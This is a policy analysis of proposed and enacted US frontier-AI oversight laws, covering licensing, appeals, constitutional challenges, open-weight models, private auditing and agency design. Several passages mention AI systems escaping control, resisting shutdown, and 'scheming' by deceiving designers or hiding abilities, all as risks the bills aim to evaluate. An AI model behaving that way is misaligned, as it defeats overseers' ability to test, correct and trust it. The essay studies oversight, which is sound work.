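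If the panel refuses, Larkfield can go to an appeal board with a fixed membership. The board can choose to reconsider the case from the beginning, without deferring to the panel. After that, Larkfield can sue. It would have trouble challenging the rules themselves, because the draft protects any rule that makes a definition or scoring criterion for frontier AI stricter. A court could set such a rule aside only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency's head had exceeded his authority. A company would rarely have the evidence to prove the first.

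### Scores, discretion and favouritism

The draft named what to score but mostly left the agency to decide how much each item would count and what total would earn a permit. Zvi called the rubrics a great start and was impressed that the Center had included a model's possible escape, but he did not want the rubrics used as a points system. A company could spend heavily on an application, collect as many points as possible, and still not know what would earn it a permit. He preferred to make more of the items fixed requirements.

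He worried more about the score for reputation and willingness, which meant that following the rules would not entitle a company to a permit. He thought it could lead the agency to deny one to Elon Musk or shut out newcomers. In Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained more harshly that the agency could attach arbitrary conditions to permits and halt research if a permitted model proved too capable. The halt is less arbitrary than he made it sound, because the training criteria asked applicants to plan for that event. His complaint about conditions is stronger, since the list of precautions the agency could require ended with an open category for others.

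Zvi also gave the best argument for discretion. A company that wants to get around a technical rule will usually find a way, so rules that ignore a company's conduct have to be much stricter to give the same protection, and honest companies have to follow them too. He supported giving the agency room to judge, while asking Congress to specify more of the criteria. The draft could have specified more without losing its flexibility, for example by limiting the reputation score to documented events such as past violations, false statements to the agency or unreported incidents.

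Random selection of judges makes it harder for a company to pick a friendly one, but similar applications may get different answers. Suppose a third of the judges in a large pool would approve a certain borderline application. If a three-judge panel decides by majority, the chance of approval is about 26%. If the company can resubmit the application twice, each time to a new panel, its chance of getting at least one approval rises to about 59%. Zvi raised the problem of resubmissions and saw no easy answer under a random system. Requiring the same panel to hear a revised application would remove much of the gain from trying again.

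He also thought the appeals guarded against the wrong mistake. Criminal courts give defendants appeals and protection from a second trial because convicting an innocent person is the worse error. With dangerous AI, in his view, wrongly approving a system is worse than wrongly refusing one, yet the company got several attempts. He would have preferred easier requirements and a single attempt.

Jules Robins, by contrast, praised the draft for resolving disputes in favour of refusal, and for giving a second person in the agency legal standing to challenge its head for being too lax. If approval did require a unanimous panel, the borderline company above would have about a 4% chance of approval with one panel and 11% with three. Robins worried, though, that confidentiality rules could stop the Deputy Administrator for Public Interest from bringing such a challenge. An official who can't disclose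 what is wrong with a permit is a weak check on it, so Zvi's objection still partly holds. Taking away the company's appeals would be a poor remedy, because a refusal without review would be easier to attack in court. The draft could instead have given the deputy an express right to appeal approvals and access to the evidence.

A commenter on Zvi's post doubted that judges should decide licence appeals, and suggested that technical experts decide them while judges make sure the process is fair. Under the draft, outside evaluators advised the panels, but the judges made the final decision on questions such as whether a company's theory of its model's growth was sound.

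### Prior restraint and computer code

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the draft an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, through a court order or a licensing requirement, instead of punishing unlawful speech afterwards. American courts are more suspicious of it than of almost any other limit on speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that publication would damage national security.

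Zvi responded to Duffield by complaining that Cato's people object to everything, and he wished for critics who would say how likely each bill was to survive in court. The complaint about Cato is fair, but it doesn't address Duffield's legal argument. Whether Duffield was right depends first on whether making or releasing an AI model is speech.

The nearest cases concern encryption software. In the 1990s the government treated it as a munition and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption method called Snuffle, argued that this stopped him from publishing and discussing his academic work. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that his source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech. Three years later a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court also ruled for him. Mark and Scher emphasise that the panel did not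 extend this protection to object code, the version that gives instructions to a machine. The ruling is not binding today, because the full court withdrew it for a rehearing and the government relaxed its export rules before the case went further.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Courts tend to be more willing to uphold a restriction the more it targets what software does rather than ideas.

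Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. This seems right as far as the Bernstein case goes, since people don't learn arguments by reading billions of numbers. But they also think the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a model's help, so someone who uses a model to write could argue that a refused permit limits his speech as well as the developer's business.

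Even if a court accepted that argument, the two authors expect permits to survive as what they call an administrative prior restraint, meaning a licensing scheme with procedures that protect the applicant. By contrast, they class secrecy rules for AI research as a classic prior restraint, which is lawful only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Both authors favour strict controls, and Scher also helped write MIRI's draft treaty, but they acknowledge weak points in their own side's position and warn that agency procedure may be too slow for AI.

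The Supreme Court's older licensing cases show where the 2024 draft was legally vulnerable. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required such a board to decide quickly and, if it refused a film, to go to court and prove its case. The 2024 draft set a flexible 60-day target and left a refused company to sue. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), about permits for marches, the Court required narrow, objective and definite standards, which are hard to reconcile with a score for reputation. In a 2002 case about permits for a Chicago park, the Court did not require *Freedman*'s procedures where permits don't depend on what the applicant wants to say, but it still required adequate standards.

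A court would therefore have to decide whether the agency was judging content. Refusing a permit because a company's weights are easy to steal has nothing to do with content. Refusing one because a model explains how to make a dangerous virus comes closer to judging content, even though the government's concern is the virus. Of the four permits, the hardware permit looks safe from this objection because chips are not speech, and the deployment permit is the most vulnerable. Duffield was right to see a serious constitutional question, but the cases don't support the certainty of "abjectly."

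Under the Center's draft, a court that found a provision unconstitutional would have to amend it to reduce major security risks as far as the Constitution permits, instead of striking it out. Matt Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, read this as a claim that AI was too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Zvi thought it was good law, since a court could then repair a provision in line with what Congress intended. Federal courts will choose between possible readings of a statute, but they have long refused to rewrite one. A judge who found the deployment permit too vague would probably strike it down and leave Congress to draft better standards.

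### Open-weight models

Most of the deployment criteria depend on the developer keeping some control over a model after release. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, because anyone can download and alter the weights. Zvi counted eight criteria and concluded that an open-weight model would fail five.

- **Alignment.** A downloader can retrain the model until its safety training no longer works.
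- **Tracing.** The developer can't follow copies that pass from one person to another.
- **Location.** The developer can't keep the model out of countries without adequate AI safety laws.
- **Later changes.** The developer can't prevent people from adding abilities or removing limits.
- **Monitoring and shutdown.** The developer can't watch or switch off a model running on someone else's computer.

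The other three, on self-replication, faster AI progress and catastrophic misuse, depend on what the model can do.

The draft nonetheless required the agency to consider fairly both the risks of open-source systems, including the difficulty of withdrawing one that later proves dangerous, and their benefits, including those of voluntary, collaborative and transparent development. It also forbade automatic decisions, so a panel would have to apply all the criteria to each open system. Open-source developers were exempt from application fees, although their applications would usually fail.

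Zvi found this evasive. He argued that if a system is dangerous enough to be high-concern, no reasonable criteria could allow its weights to circulate freely, and that the law should be explicit about this. He challenged supporters of open weights to propose another way to achieve the bill's aims and said none had.

Zvi's argument assumes that every high-concern system is dangerous, but a score of 80% on one listed benchmark was enough to put a system in that tier. Llama 3, which anyone could download, might have crossed that line in 2024 without causing much alarm. Such a model would score well on the three criteria about dangerous abilities, and a panel told to weigh benefits might sensibly approve its release despite the five failures. The clause on fair consideration would have been useful mainly for models like this. Zvi's conclusion does hold for a model that could help someone make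 a biological weapon, since it is hard to see what benefit would outweigh the five failures.

Chilson claimed in Reason that open-source projects would have to verify and track all their users and ensure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, called this false and pointed to the fee exemption and the duty to treat open approaches fairly. Neither point addresses tracking. The criteria for weights did include whether an applicant knew its customers' real identities, and the deployment criteria included a tracing plan. But Chilson's claim was too broad, because small open-source projects would have stayed in the lower tiers, where no permits applied. Green-Lowe also wrote that the draft explicitly exempted harmless systems such as weather models, whereas Zvi found a short application form for them, which would still have been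 a light burden.

A permit system in one country also can't stop a foreign company from releasing a model's weights. The draft made it an offence to use a frontier model without a permit, so in principle an American who downloaded an unapproved Chinese model could have broken the law. The ban would have been hard to enforce against individual users, and would have had more effect on cloud companies and large firms.

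### Review before release in two Senate bills

The two Senate bills would give the government less power over developers than the 2024 draft would have, and neither would require a permit for training. Neither bill would cover Larkfield's model, at about 3.9×10^24 FLOP, because both have a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Under S. 5616, whose sponsors included Senator Romney, a company that wanted to release a covered model would first have to test it with an evaluation designed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce, then submit the results with a written notice. Review would be optional, since the U.S. Senate text states that the Under Secretary "may initiate a review" after receiving the notice. The Under Secretary would have to finish any review within 90 days of accepting the notice and tell the company the result within five more days. The Under Secretary could prohibit release after finding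 that the model posed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security that had not been sufficiently mitigated.

The evaluation would compare the model with what a person could do towards creating such a threat without any covered model. This is a sensible test, because a model that only repeats textbook information adds little danger. But the bill barred the Under Secretary from requiring evaluations for any other kind of risk. The review would not cover a model that deceived its developers or resisted shutdown unless that behaviour also raised, for example, a cyber risk. The bill therefore did not address the danger for which the Center had wanted permits before training.

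If the Under Secretary prohibited release, he would have to explain why. The company could ask for a second review, which he would have to complete within another 90 days. It could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision. A company that used every step in turn could wait about 280 days, including five days for notice of each review. The bill does not address lawsuits by developers, who would normally rely on the general federal statute on challenges to agency action.

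The U.S. Senate text of S. 5616 does not expressly require companies to wait for the review before releasing a model. It forbids the release of a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited, with prison for knowing violations, but a model under review has not yet been prohibited. A company could therefore release a model the day after sending its notice. A later prohibition might still help if the model runs on the company's own computers. The bill also expressly treats an open-source release as deployment, but no order could recall copies already downloaded. The Secretary could probably close this gap by regulation, because the bill lets him set timelines for its notice requirements. A sentence forbidding release until the 90 days had passed would have been safer.

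If officials don't respond to a developer, the 2024 draft bars the developer from proceeding, while S. 5616 allows the release. An understaffed agency would therefore delay every developer under the draft, but let models through unexamined under S. 5616. With $50 million authorised for the whole of S. 5616, unexamined releases would have been a real possibility.

Published criteria and written reasons may matter more to developers now than when Romney filed the bill. In 2026, the advocacy group ARI claimed that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI made the claim in support of its own blueprint for federal AI law, and the claim needs confirmation. If the claim is true, S. 5616 would give companies protections they now lack.

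Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act, a U.S. Senate bill, makes testing compulsory but lets developers that comply release a system even if its test results are terrible. Every covered developer must take part in the Department of Energy's testing programme and give the department whatever it needs to run it, which may include code, training data and weights. Nobody may release a covered system without complying, and the fine is at least $1 million a day.

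The testing covers much more than in S. 5616, including loss of control and "scheming behavior", which the bill defines as an AI system deceiving its designers or operators, for instance by hiding its abilities. Developers that have begun a training run must also participate, so the department could ask for information well before release. Open-source release counts as deployment in this bill too.

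The U.S. Senate text does not define participation or set a deadline for finishing a test. A developer might argue that it complies once it has enrolled and answered every request. The department might reply that participation requires completing the tests, which would let it informally delay release with no time limit or appeal process. A company facing penalties of $1 million a day would be unlikely to dispute this in court, so the vagueness would tend to favour the department.

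Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) recognised that the bill gives the department no power to regulate developers, but called compulsory disclosure and fines together a de facto regulatory scheme that was certain to become an active one. It also noted that the bill provides no new funding. Active regulation is not certain, because Congress would have to pass another law to create it. The Secretary of Energy would only have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommendations on licensing requirements, and update it every year. The programme would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

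## Private auditors in place of government reviewers

The 2024 permits depended on an agency with enough experts to judge every application. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 draft kept the permit but assigned most of the review to private auditors. According to the group's announcement, an independent auditor would have to certify that a frontier system had enough safeguards to prevent a catastrophe. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would then review the audit and could demand further safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

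Green-Lowe gave the Center's two reasons in a 2025 appeal for donations. The first was that the new text was "more Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy and administrative law. The second was that it would give evaluators more bargaining power. Some developers already hire outside evaluators, but no federal law requires it, so the evaluators have to accept whatever access they get. Green-Lowe wrote that most evaluations cover a preview or prototype without all the abilities of the final product, and that even these are often rushed. If a company needs a satisfactory audit before it can release a model, the evaluator can insist on access to the final version.

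That argument depends on the agency being able to recognise a bad audit. Green-Lowe wanted a small office with special hiring powers to recruit people who could tell whether an audit was accurate and complete. Checking an audit should take fewer people than conducting one, but the office would still need the same kind of experts that the 2024 draft needed. Without them, it would end up approving whatever the auditors sent.

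The Center's announcement mentions only the deployment permit, one of four in the 2024 draft. If only deployment still needed a permit, a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally before any auditor had to certify it. That would be a large concession for a group worried about loss of control.

### Who licenses the auditors in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act requires two separate private checks. Every large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to audit whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. This auditor needs no federal licence. A very large frontier developer must also retain an independent verification organization, a licensed private body that judges whether the company's safety measures are good enough. A company that follows a weak framework could pass the audit but fail the verification, although federal minimum standards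 would limit how weak the framework could be.

Roll Call reported that the sponsors' June 2026 discussion draft required verification for every developer with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The July bill requires it only for very large developers, a much smaller group.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verification organizations and have 180 days to write the rules. An applicant would have to submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will keep them current, how it will get companies to correct problems, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels would advise on these decisions.

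The bill also requires the Under Secretary to revoke a licence on certain grounds, including a misleading plan, obsolete methods and a loss of independence. An organization also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protections, unless it reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, and the developer failed to act. This gives auditors a reason to report problems at a paying client. The same rule encourages them to list every conceivable problem in every report, which would protect their licences but make the serious warnings harder to find.

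The bill's conflict-of-interest rules are more specific for the yearly audit than for verification. In the yearly audit, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. For verification organizations, the bill requires the Under Secretary to write the rules. Those rules must make the organizations report their funding and revenue and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry.

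A very large developer must hire a verifier within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take the work. This is fair to developers, who can't hire a verifier until one is available. But if no applicant ever qualifies, the duty never begins, and the bill provides no public examiner to do the work instead.

### From an assessment to a referral

The private auditor, or verification organization, decides how often to report but must do so at least every six months. Suppose it sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary on 1 March. Both receive it at the same time, so the developer has no formal chance to soften it. By 15 March the developer must tell the auditor how it is responding to the recommendations, and the auditor then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate. By 31 March the developer must send the opinion to the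 Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report. If new information later undermines a favourable finding, the auditor must report that within seven days. The assessments also cover unreleased models that a company uses internally, which partly addresses loss of control.

The auditor applies an odd standard, under which mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose a developer expects $100 billion in benefits from a model, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. On a simple expected-value reading, the developer could accept any chance of catastrophe below 10%. The sponsors are very unlikely to have wanted that, and the Under Secretary could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments. But as written, the standard allows more danger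 as a model becomes more valuable, and requires safety auditors to forecast economic benefits. Under the Center's 2025 test, safeguards had to be sufficient to prevent a catastrophe, whatever the model's benefits.

The independent verification section doesn't expressly require a developer to carry out the auditor's recommendations. Fines of up to $1 million a day apply if a company denies access, misses a report or misstates something important, but a company that truthfully reports an inadequate response to the recommendations has met its reporting duties. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to write provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action." That requirement is among the rules for licensing and overseeing auditors, however, so a developer could argue that it doesn't authorize orders to developers.

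If an auditor decides that a model's inadequate protections pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can consider an emergency order. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, the duty could cover a serious risk that exists today even if the harm is years away, though many auditors would probably wait for something closer to an emergency. The 72 hours start when the auditor makes its decision, so a hesitant auditor can postpone the deadline by putting off the decision. An auditor may report other violations of the verification rules to the Attorney General, but doesn't have to.

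The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to study verification organizations every year. The office must count the licensed organizations, assess whether they can meet demand, identify what keeps new ones from entering the market, and evaluate how independent they are from the AI industry. The first study is due a year after enactment, when there may be few or no completed assessments to examine.

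### The Illinois audit

Illinois has already enacted an audit requirement in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the yearly audits begin a year later.

The Illinois audits apply to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also reports. A laboratory that spent $5 billion and had $400 million in revenue in a year would be exempt from the Illinois audit but would still need the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit.

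Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the auditor must identify material deviations from the law's requirements and recommend improvements where appropriate. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted report, and send the report to the state attorney general and the agency that oversees the law. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits more broadly as examinations of model risks and mitigations. The difference matters because an auditor who checks only compliance could approve a company that has thorough paperwork but a dangerous model.

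The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit is very similar to the one in Illinois's SB 315, with the same ban on financial interests and the same 30 days for publication. If Congress passed the federal bill, however, companies might never have to undergo the Illinois audits. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the state laws that the bill's preemption clause targets.

### Blocking a release and reporting on it

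Under some audit rules, a company can't lawfully release a product until the result is satisfactory. Under others, the audit only informs officials and the public, and the company can release the product whatever the auditor found. The Center's 2025 draft takes the first approach, because the agency can refuse a permit. The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law take the second.

| Text | What the auditor judges | When | Can a bad result stop release? |
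|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 draft | Whether safeguards are enough to prevent a catastrophe | Before deployment | Yes, if the agency refuses a permit |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Whether the company follows its own framework | Every year | No |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Whether the company's safety measures are adequate | At least every six months | Only through a separate emergency order |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the company complies with the law | Every year from 2028 | No |

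Suppose an auditor finds that a large company's new model gives dangerous help with making a virus. Under the 2025 draft, the agency could refuse the permit, which would block the release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could release the model while the auditor's report went through the steps above, unless the Secretary issued an emergency order. Under the Illinois law, the finding might not become public until the next yearly report, possibly many months after the release.

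Leading developers also disagree about whether review should be able to block deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's (2026) markup of OpenAI's blueprint for federal law contrasts OpenAI's proposed evaluator, which couldn't block deployment, with Anthropic's proposed regime, which could. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes that the government itself vet the most powerful models and keep any that fail off the market.

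A private auditor can also decide by itself whether a product may be sold. In the United States, private certification bodies working under the Federal Communications Commission approve many radio devices before companies may sell them. The government has a much larger role in certifying aircraft, which makes sense because an aircraft failure is much worse than radio interference. By that comparison, the government should have a strong role in overseeing frontier AI if the Center is right about the danger. The Center's combination of private audit and public permit provides for such a role better than the FRONTIER Act does.

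But requiring an auditor's approval before release makes the auditor's independence more important. As Green-Lowe argued, this requirement gives evaluators more power to demand access. It also gives the company a stronger reason to find a lenient evaluator, since a refusal could delay a product worth billions.

### Who pays the auditor

The FRONTIER Act would have developers hire and pay their own auditors. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of New York's law, argues that a company that pays an assessor and decides whether to rehire it has considerable leverage over the assessor's findings, even with rules against conflicts of interest. It proposes that an independent body accredit assessors. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this by licensing verification organizations, but the yearly auditors don't need a licence.

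Licensing auditors also leaves developers with most of their leverage over them. Only a few companies are likely to qualify as very large, so a verification organization could lose much of its income if one client left. The bill's verification section does not prevent a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one, though the Under Secretary might address this in the conflict-of-interest rules.

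Other industries have had this problem. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding debts that Andersen had not made it disclose properly. Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, but the companies still pay their auditors.

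The best experimental evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and three other economists studied for two years. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually higher. In a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. AI safety is harder to recheck than factory emissions, but random assignment and a common pool would both work for AI. The Under Secretary could collect a fee from each very large developer and choose its auditor from the licensed list, once the list was long enough.

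ARI (2026) proposes that government examiners start the work and that the government later assign accredited private verifiers to help. The government would remain the only body that could impose binding consequences. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, because insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a developer. That would improve incentives where losses are ordinary, but insurers have almost no past catastrophes on which to base prices, and the worst catastrophes would cost more than any insurer could pay.

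The FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach and shields its licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits. If a model that an organization assessed causes a catastrophe, victims can sue the organization only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they can prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill rules out willful misconduct if the organization followed its legal obligations and the official guidance. Without such protection, few firms would take the work, since one missed flaw could bankrupt them. But it leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for carelessness, so the design depends on an Under Secretary who is willing to revoke licences.

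The sponsors acknowledged the risk to auditors' independence by including the conflict rules and the yearly federal study, which must recommend ways to protect that independence. An opinion piece in Accounting Today calls auditors licensed by the state and paid by the companies a real improvement but argues that Congress should require much stronger independence. That seems right, and paying auditors from a common pool would be a modest change to the bill.

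### Whether the auditors have the skill and access

Verification organizations may struggle to find auditors who are both competent and independent. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the laboratories that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A verification organization would therefore have to recruit from the industry it audits. Strict conflict-of-interest rules could disqualify many of the best candidates, such as those who still hold shares in a former employer.

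Audit methods are also immature. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier systems at scale. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the audit methods such regimes would need do not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act leaves much of the work of developing them to applicants, who propose their own tests. Competition might produce better methods, but the Under Secretary would have to judge every plan without an accepted standard, and two licensed auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

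The 2025 draft shares this weakness, since a government reviewer can't reliably check an audit if nobody knows what a good one looks like. This uncertainty is also a reason to start audits soon, because auditors will learn faster by examining real systems than by waiting for a finished method. If the method is wrong, an audit that only informs does less damage than one that developers must pass before proceeding.

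Green-Lowe's complaint that evaluators see the wrong model is easier to fix by law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that audits should rest on deep, secure access to non-public information, which is standard in established industries but missing from current AI assessments. The FRONTIER Act requires a very large developer to give its verification organization access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and requires the auditor to report any material limit on that access. The sponsors' summary describes the access as available "at any time", but the bill requires "timely access upon request", which gives a reluctant company some room to delay.

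The government needs skilled people as well. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the June draft was "just words on paper" without federal workers to pursue enforcement, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The draft would partly address this by authorising $100 million a year for three years for the federal testing body CAISI. The Cato Institute considered government capacity to check the audits one of the draft's two main mechanisms. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act lists no such funding, so the Under Secretary might have to license and supervise the auditors with few staff.

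### Trade secrets

NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally supported the sponsors' effort but objected to the audits. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, told Roll Call in June that an "aggressive auditing regime" and the data-sharing rules could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records at risk. An auditor with full access could learn a developer's most valuable methods and might also work for that developer's rivals.

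"Entrepreneurs" is a stretch, since even the June draft limited the audits to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Under the July bill, a developer can require auditors to read material on its premises during the yearly audit and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. It can also impose reasonable, narrowly tailored confidentiality rules on a verification organization, and the organization's subcontractors have the same duties it does. Companies can redact trade secrets from published reports, and the verification reports are exempt from public records requests.

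A leak is still possible. Accounting firms have long audited competing companies under similar duties of confidence, but they rarely handle a file as valuable as a frontier model's weights. The bill allows developers to keep the weights on their computers and let auditors run tests there, which would remove much of the danger.

Trahan answered industry in general terms, saying the package would bring real accountability without "smothering American innovation". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, defended the private verifiers more directly, arguing that doing without them would be riskier than relying on them.

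The secrecy rules may be a bigger problem for the public than for the companies. A developer can also redact its "risk-prevention mechanisms" from a published verification report, and these are much of what an outside reader would need to judge whether a model is safe. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, and the Under Secretary can review any that a federal or state attorney general considers too broad. But the bill gives researchers and journalists no way to request that review if they suspect a company has hidden a bad finding.

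## A new federal agency and its watch over chips and data centres

Permits and audits both depend on officials who can recognise a dangerous AI system. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would have created a new agency for this work, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head the President would appoint and the Senate would confirm. The agency would have sent Congress a yearly report with statistics on its activities.

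### Staff and industry ties

By Zvi's reading, the agency could hire faster than the civil service normally can and pay up to 150% of base pay for many posts. The top of the ordinary federal scale in 2024 was about $160,000 before local supplements, so the maximum salary would have been around $240,000. Zvi thought the extra pay was necessary, though leading AI companies pay their best researchers several times as much.

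Senior officials could not own shares in AI companies, and could not have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. After leaving, they could not lobby for three years and could accept only "reasonable compensation". Zvi worried that there would be a revolving door between the agency and the laboratories, but also that these limits were too harsh. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI early in 2021 and joined the government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024, would barely have qualified. Anyone who had worked on GPT-4 at OpenAI would have had to wait until at least 2025.

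A gentler rule would keep officials out of their old employer's cases, but a former OpenAI employee could still judge Google's applications. A one-year ban for technical staff and a three-year ban for the head would be a reasonable compromise, because technical staff need recent knowledge more than the head does, and the head has more power to do favours.

Jules Robins considered the draft's heavy reliance on top officials who embraced its purpose one of its biggest failings. The Deputy Administrator for Public Interest, who had standing to challenge the agency's head, partly offset this weakness. But the draft gave rulemaking to the head, and while the deputy could contest a bad permit, they would have had more trouble with a head who never wrote the rules.

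### Rules that Congress could reject

Under the Congressional Review Act, a major regulation normally cannot take effect for 60 days. Congress can cancel it by joint resolution, and the agency may not then reissue it in substantially the same form. The president can already waive this delay for emergencies and national security. The 2024 draft gave the agency's head a similar power when waiting would leave a major security risk uncontained, and Congress could still cancel the rule afterwards.

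Congress would rarely have used that power against a sitting president's appointee. The president can veto a joint resolution, like a bill, and nearly every successful one has come soon after the White House changed parties.

The draft then weakened the ban on reissuing rules that Congress has cancelled. A new rule would count as different if it changed one material threshold or consequence by at least 20%. If Congress cancelled a rule with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the agency could reissue it with a stricter threshold of 8×10^24. Neil Chilson, who called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read, singled out this part. Zvi conceded that Chilson had a strong point and wanted the 20% clause removed. The clause also cites the wrong section of the Congressional Review Act, an error that the Office of the Legislative Counsel would probably have caught.

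A neighbouring clause, which states that Congress intended to delegate authority over major AI risks, is easier to defend. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to power-plant emissions in 2022, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. The clause is the kind of statement the doctrine requires, although Zvi disliked the accompanying instruction to interpret the whole act broadly.

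### A new agency or an existing department

Zvi asked an acquaintance with experience in politics outside AI to read the draft without hearing his own opinion. The acquaintance called it "a very good v1" but thought creating a new agency was a serious mistake, because an existing one could start sooner and handle logistics and enforcement better. Zvi considered the question open, since a new agency might move faster once it was running, attract better people and develop a culture suited to the work.

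A new federal agency can be slow to start. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, it opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. A similar delay would have caused problems under the 2024 draft because the new agency's head appointed the judges who decided permits.

An existing department may have conflicting duties, however. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished the commission and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commerce Department, where most of the introduced bills put their AI office, exists largely to promote American business. As a compromise, Congress could build up an office inside Commerce and separate it later, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited its predecessor's regulatory staff.

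Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates, is a danger for both a standalone agency and a large department. An agency that deals with only a few AI companies would depend on them for information and recruits. A large department has other responsibilities and would depend on them less, but its leaders may trade AI safety for other goals.

Commerce's AI testing body has already changed direction with the presidency. The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI and at first resisted AI regulation. By May 2026 it was pushing for evaluations of frontier models again, which Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, described to Fortune (2026) as "a 180". The new push focused more on immediate national security risks than on existential dangers. A separate agency would also have been vulnerable to such changes, since the President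 would appoint its head. Setting an office's duties and funding in law would protect it more than making it a separate agency would.

The Center was willing to accept less than a new agency. The Center, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all endorsed a 2024 House bill for a federal centre to research and evaluate AI safety, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). The Center's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* also praised S. 5616, which would have put a review office inside the Commerce Department.

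By 2026 the argument for using an existing body rather than a new agency had more support. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports opposition to any new rulemaking body for AI and support for existing agencies and industry-led standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI's blueprint for federal law also proposed a stronger CAISI.

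### The office in Commerce

Under S. 5616, the President would appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, with Senate confirmation, to run an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The Under Secretary would need national security experience, and the staff would need expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. Eight named agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more.

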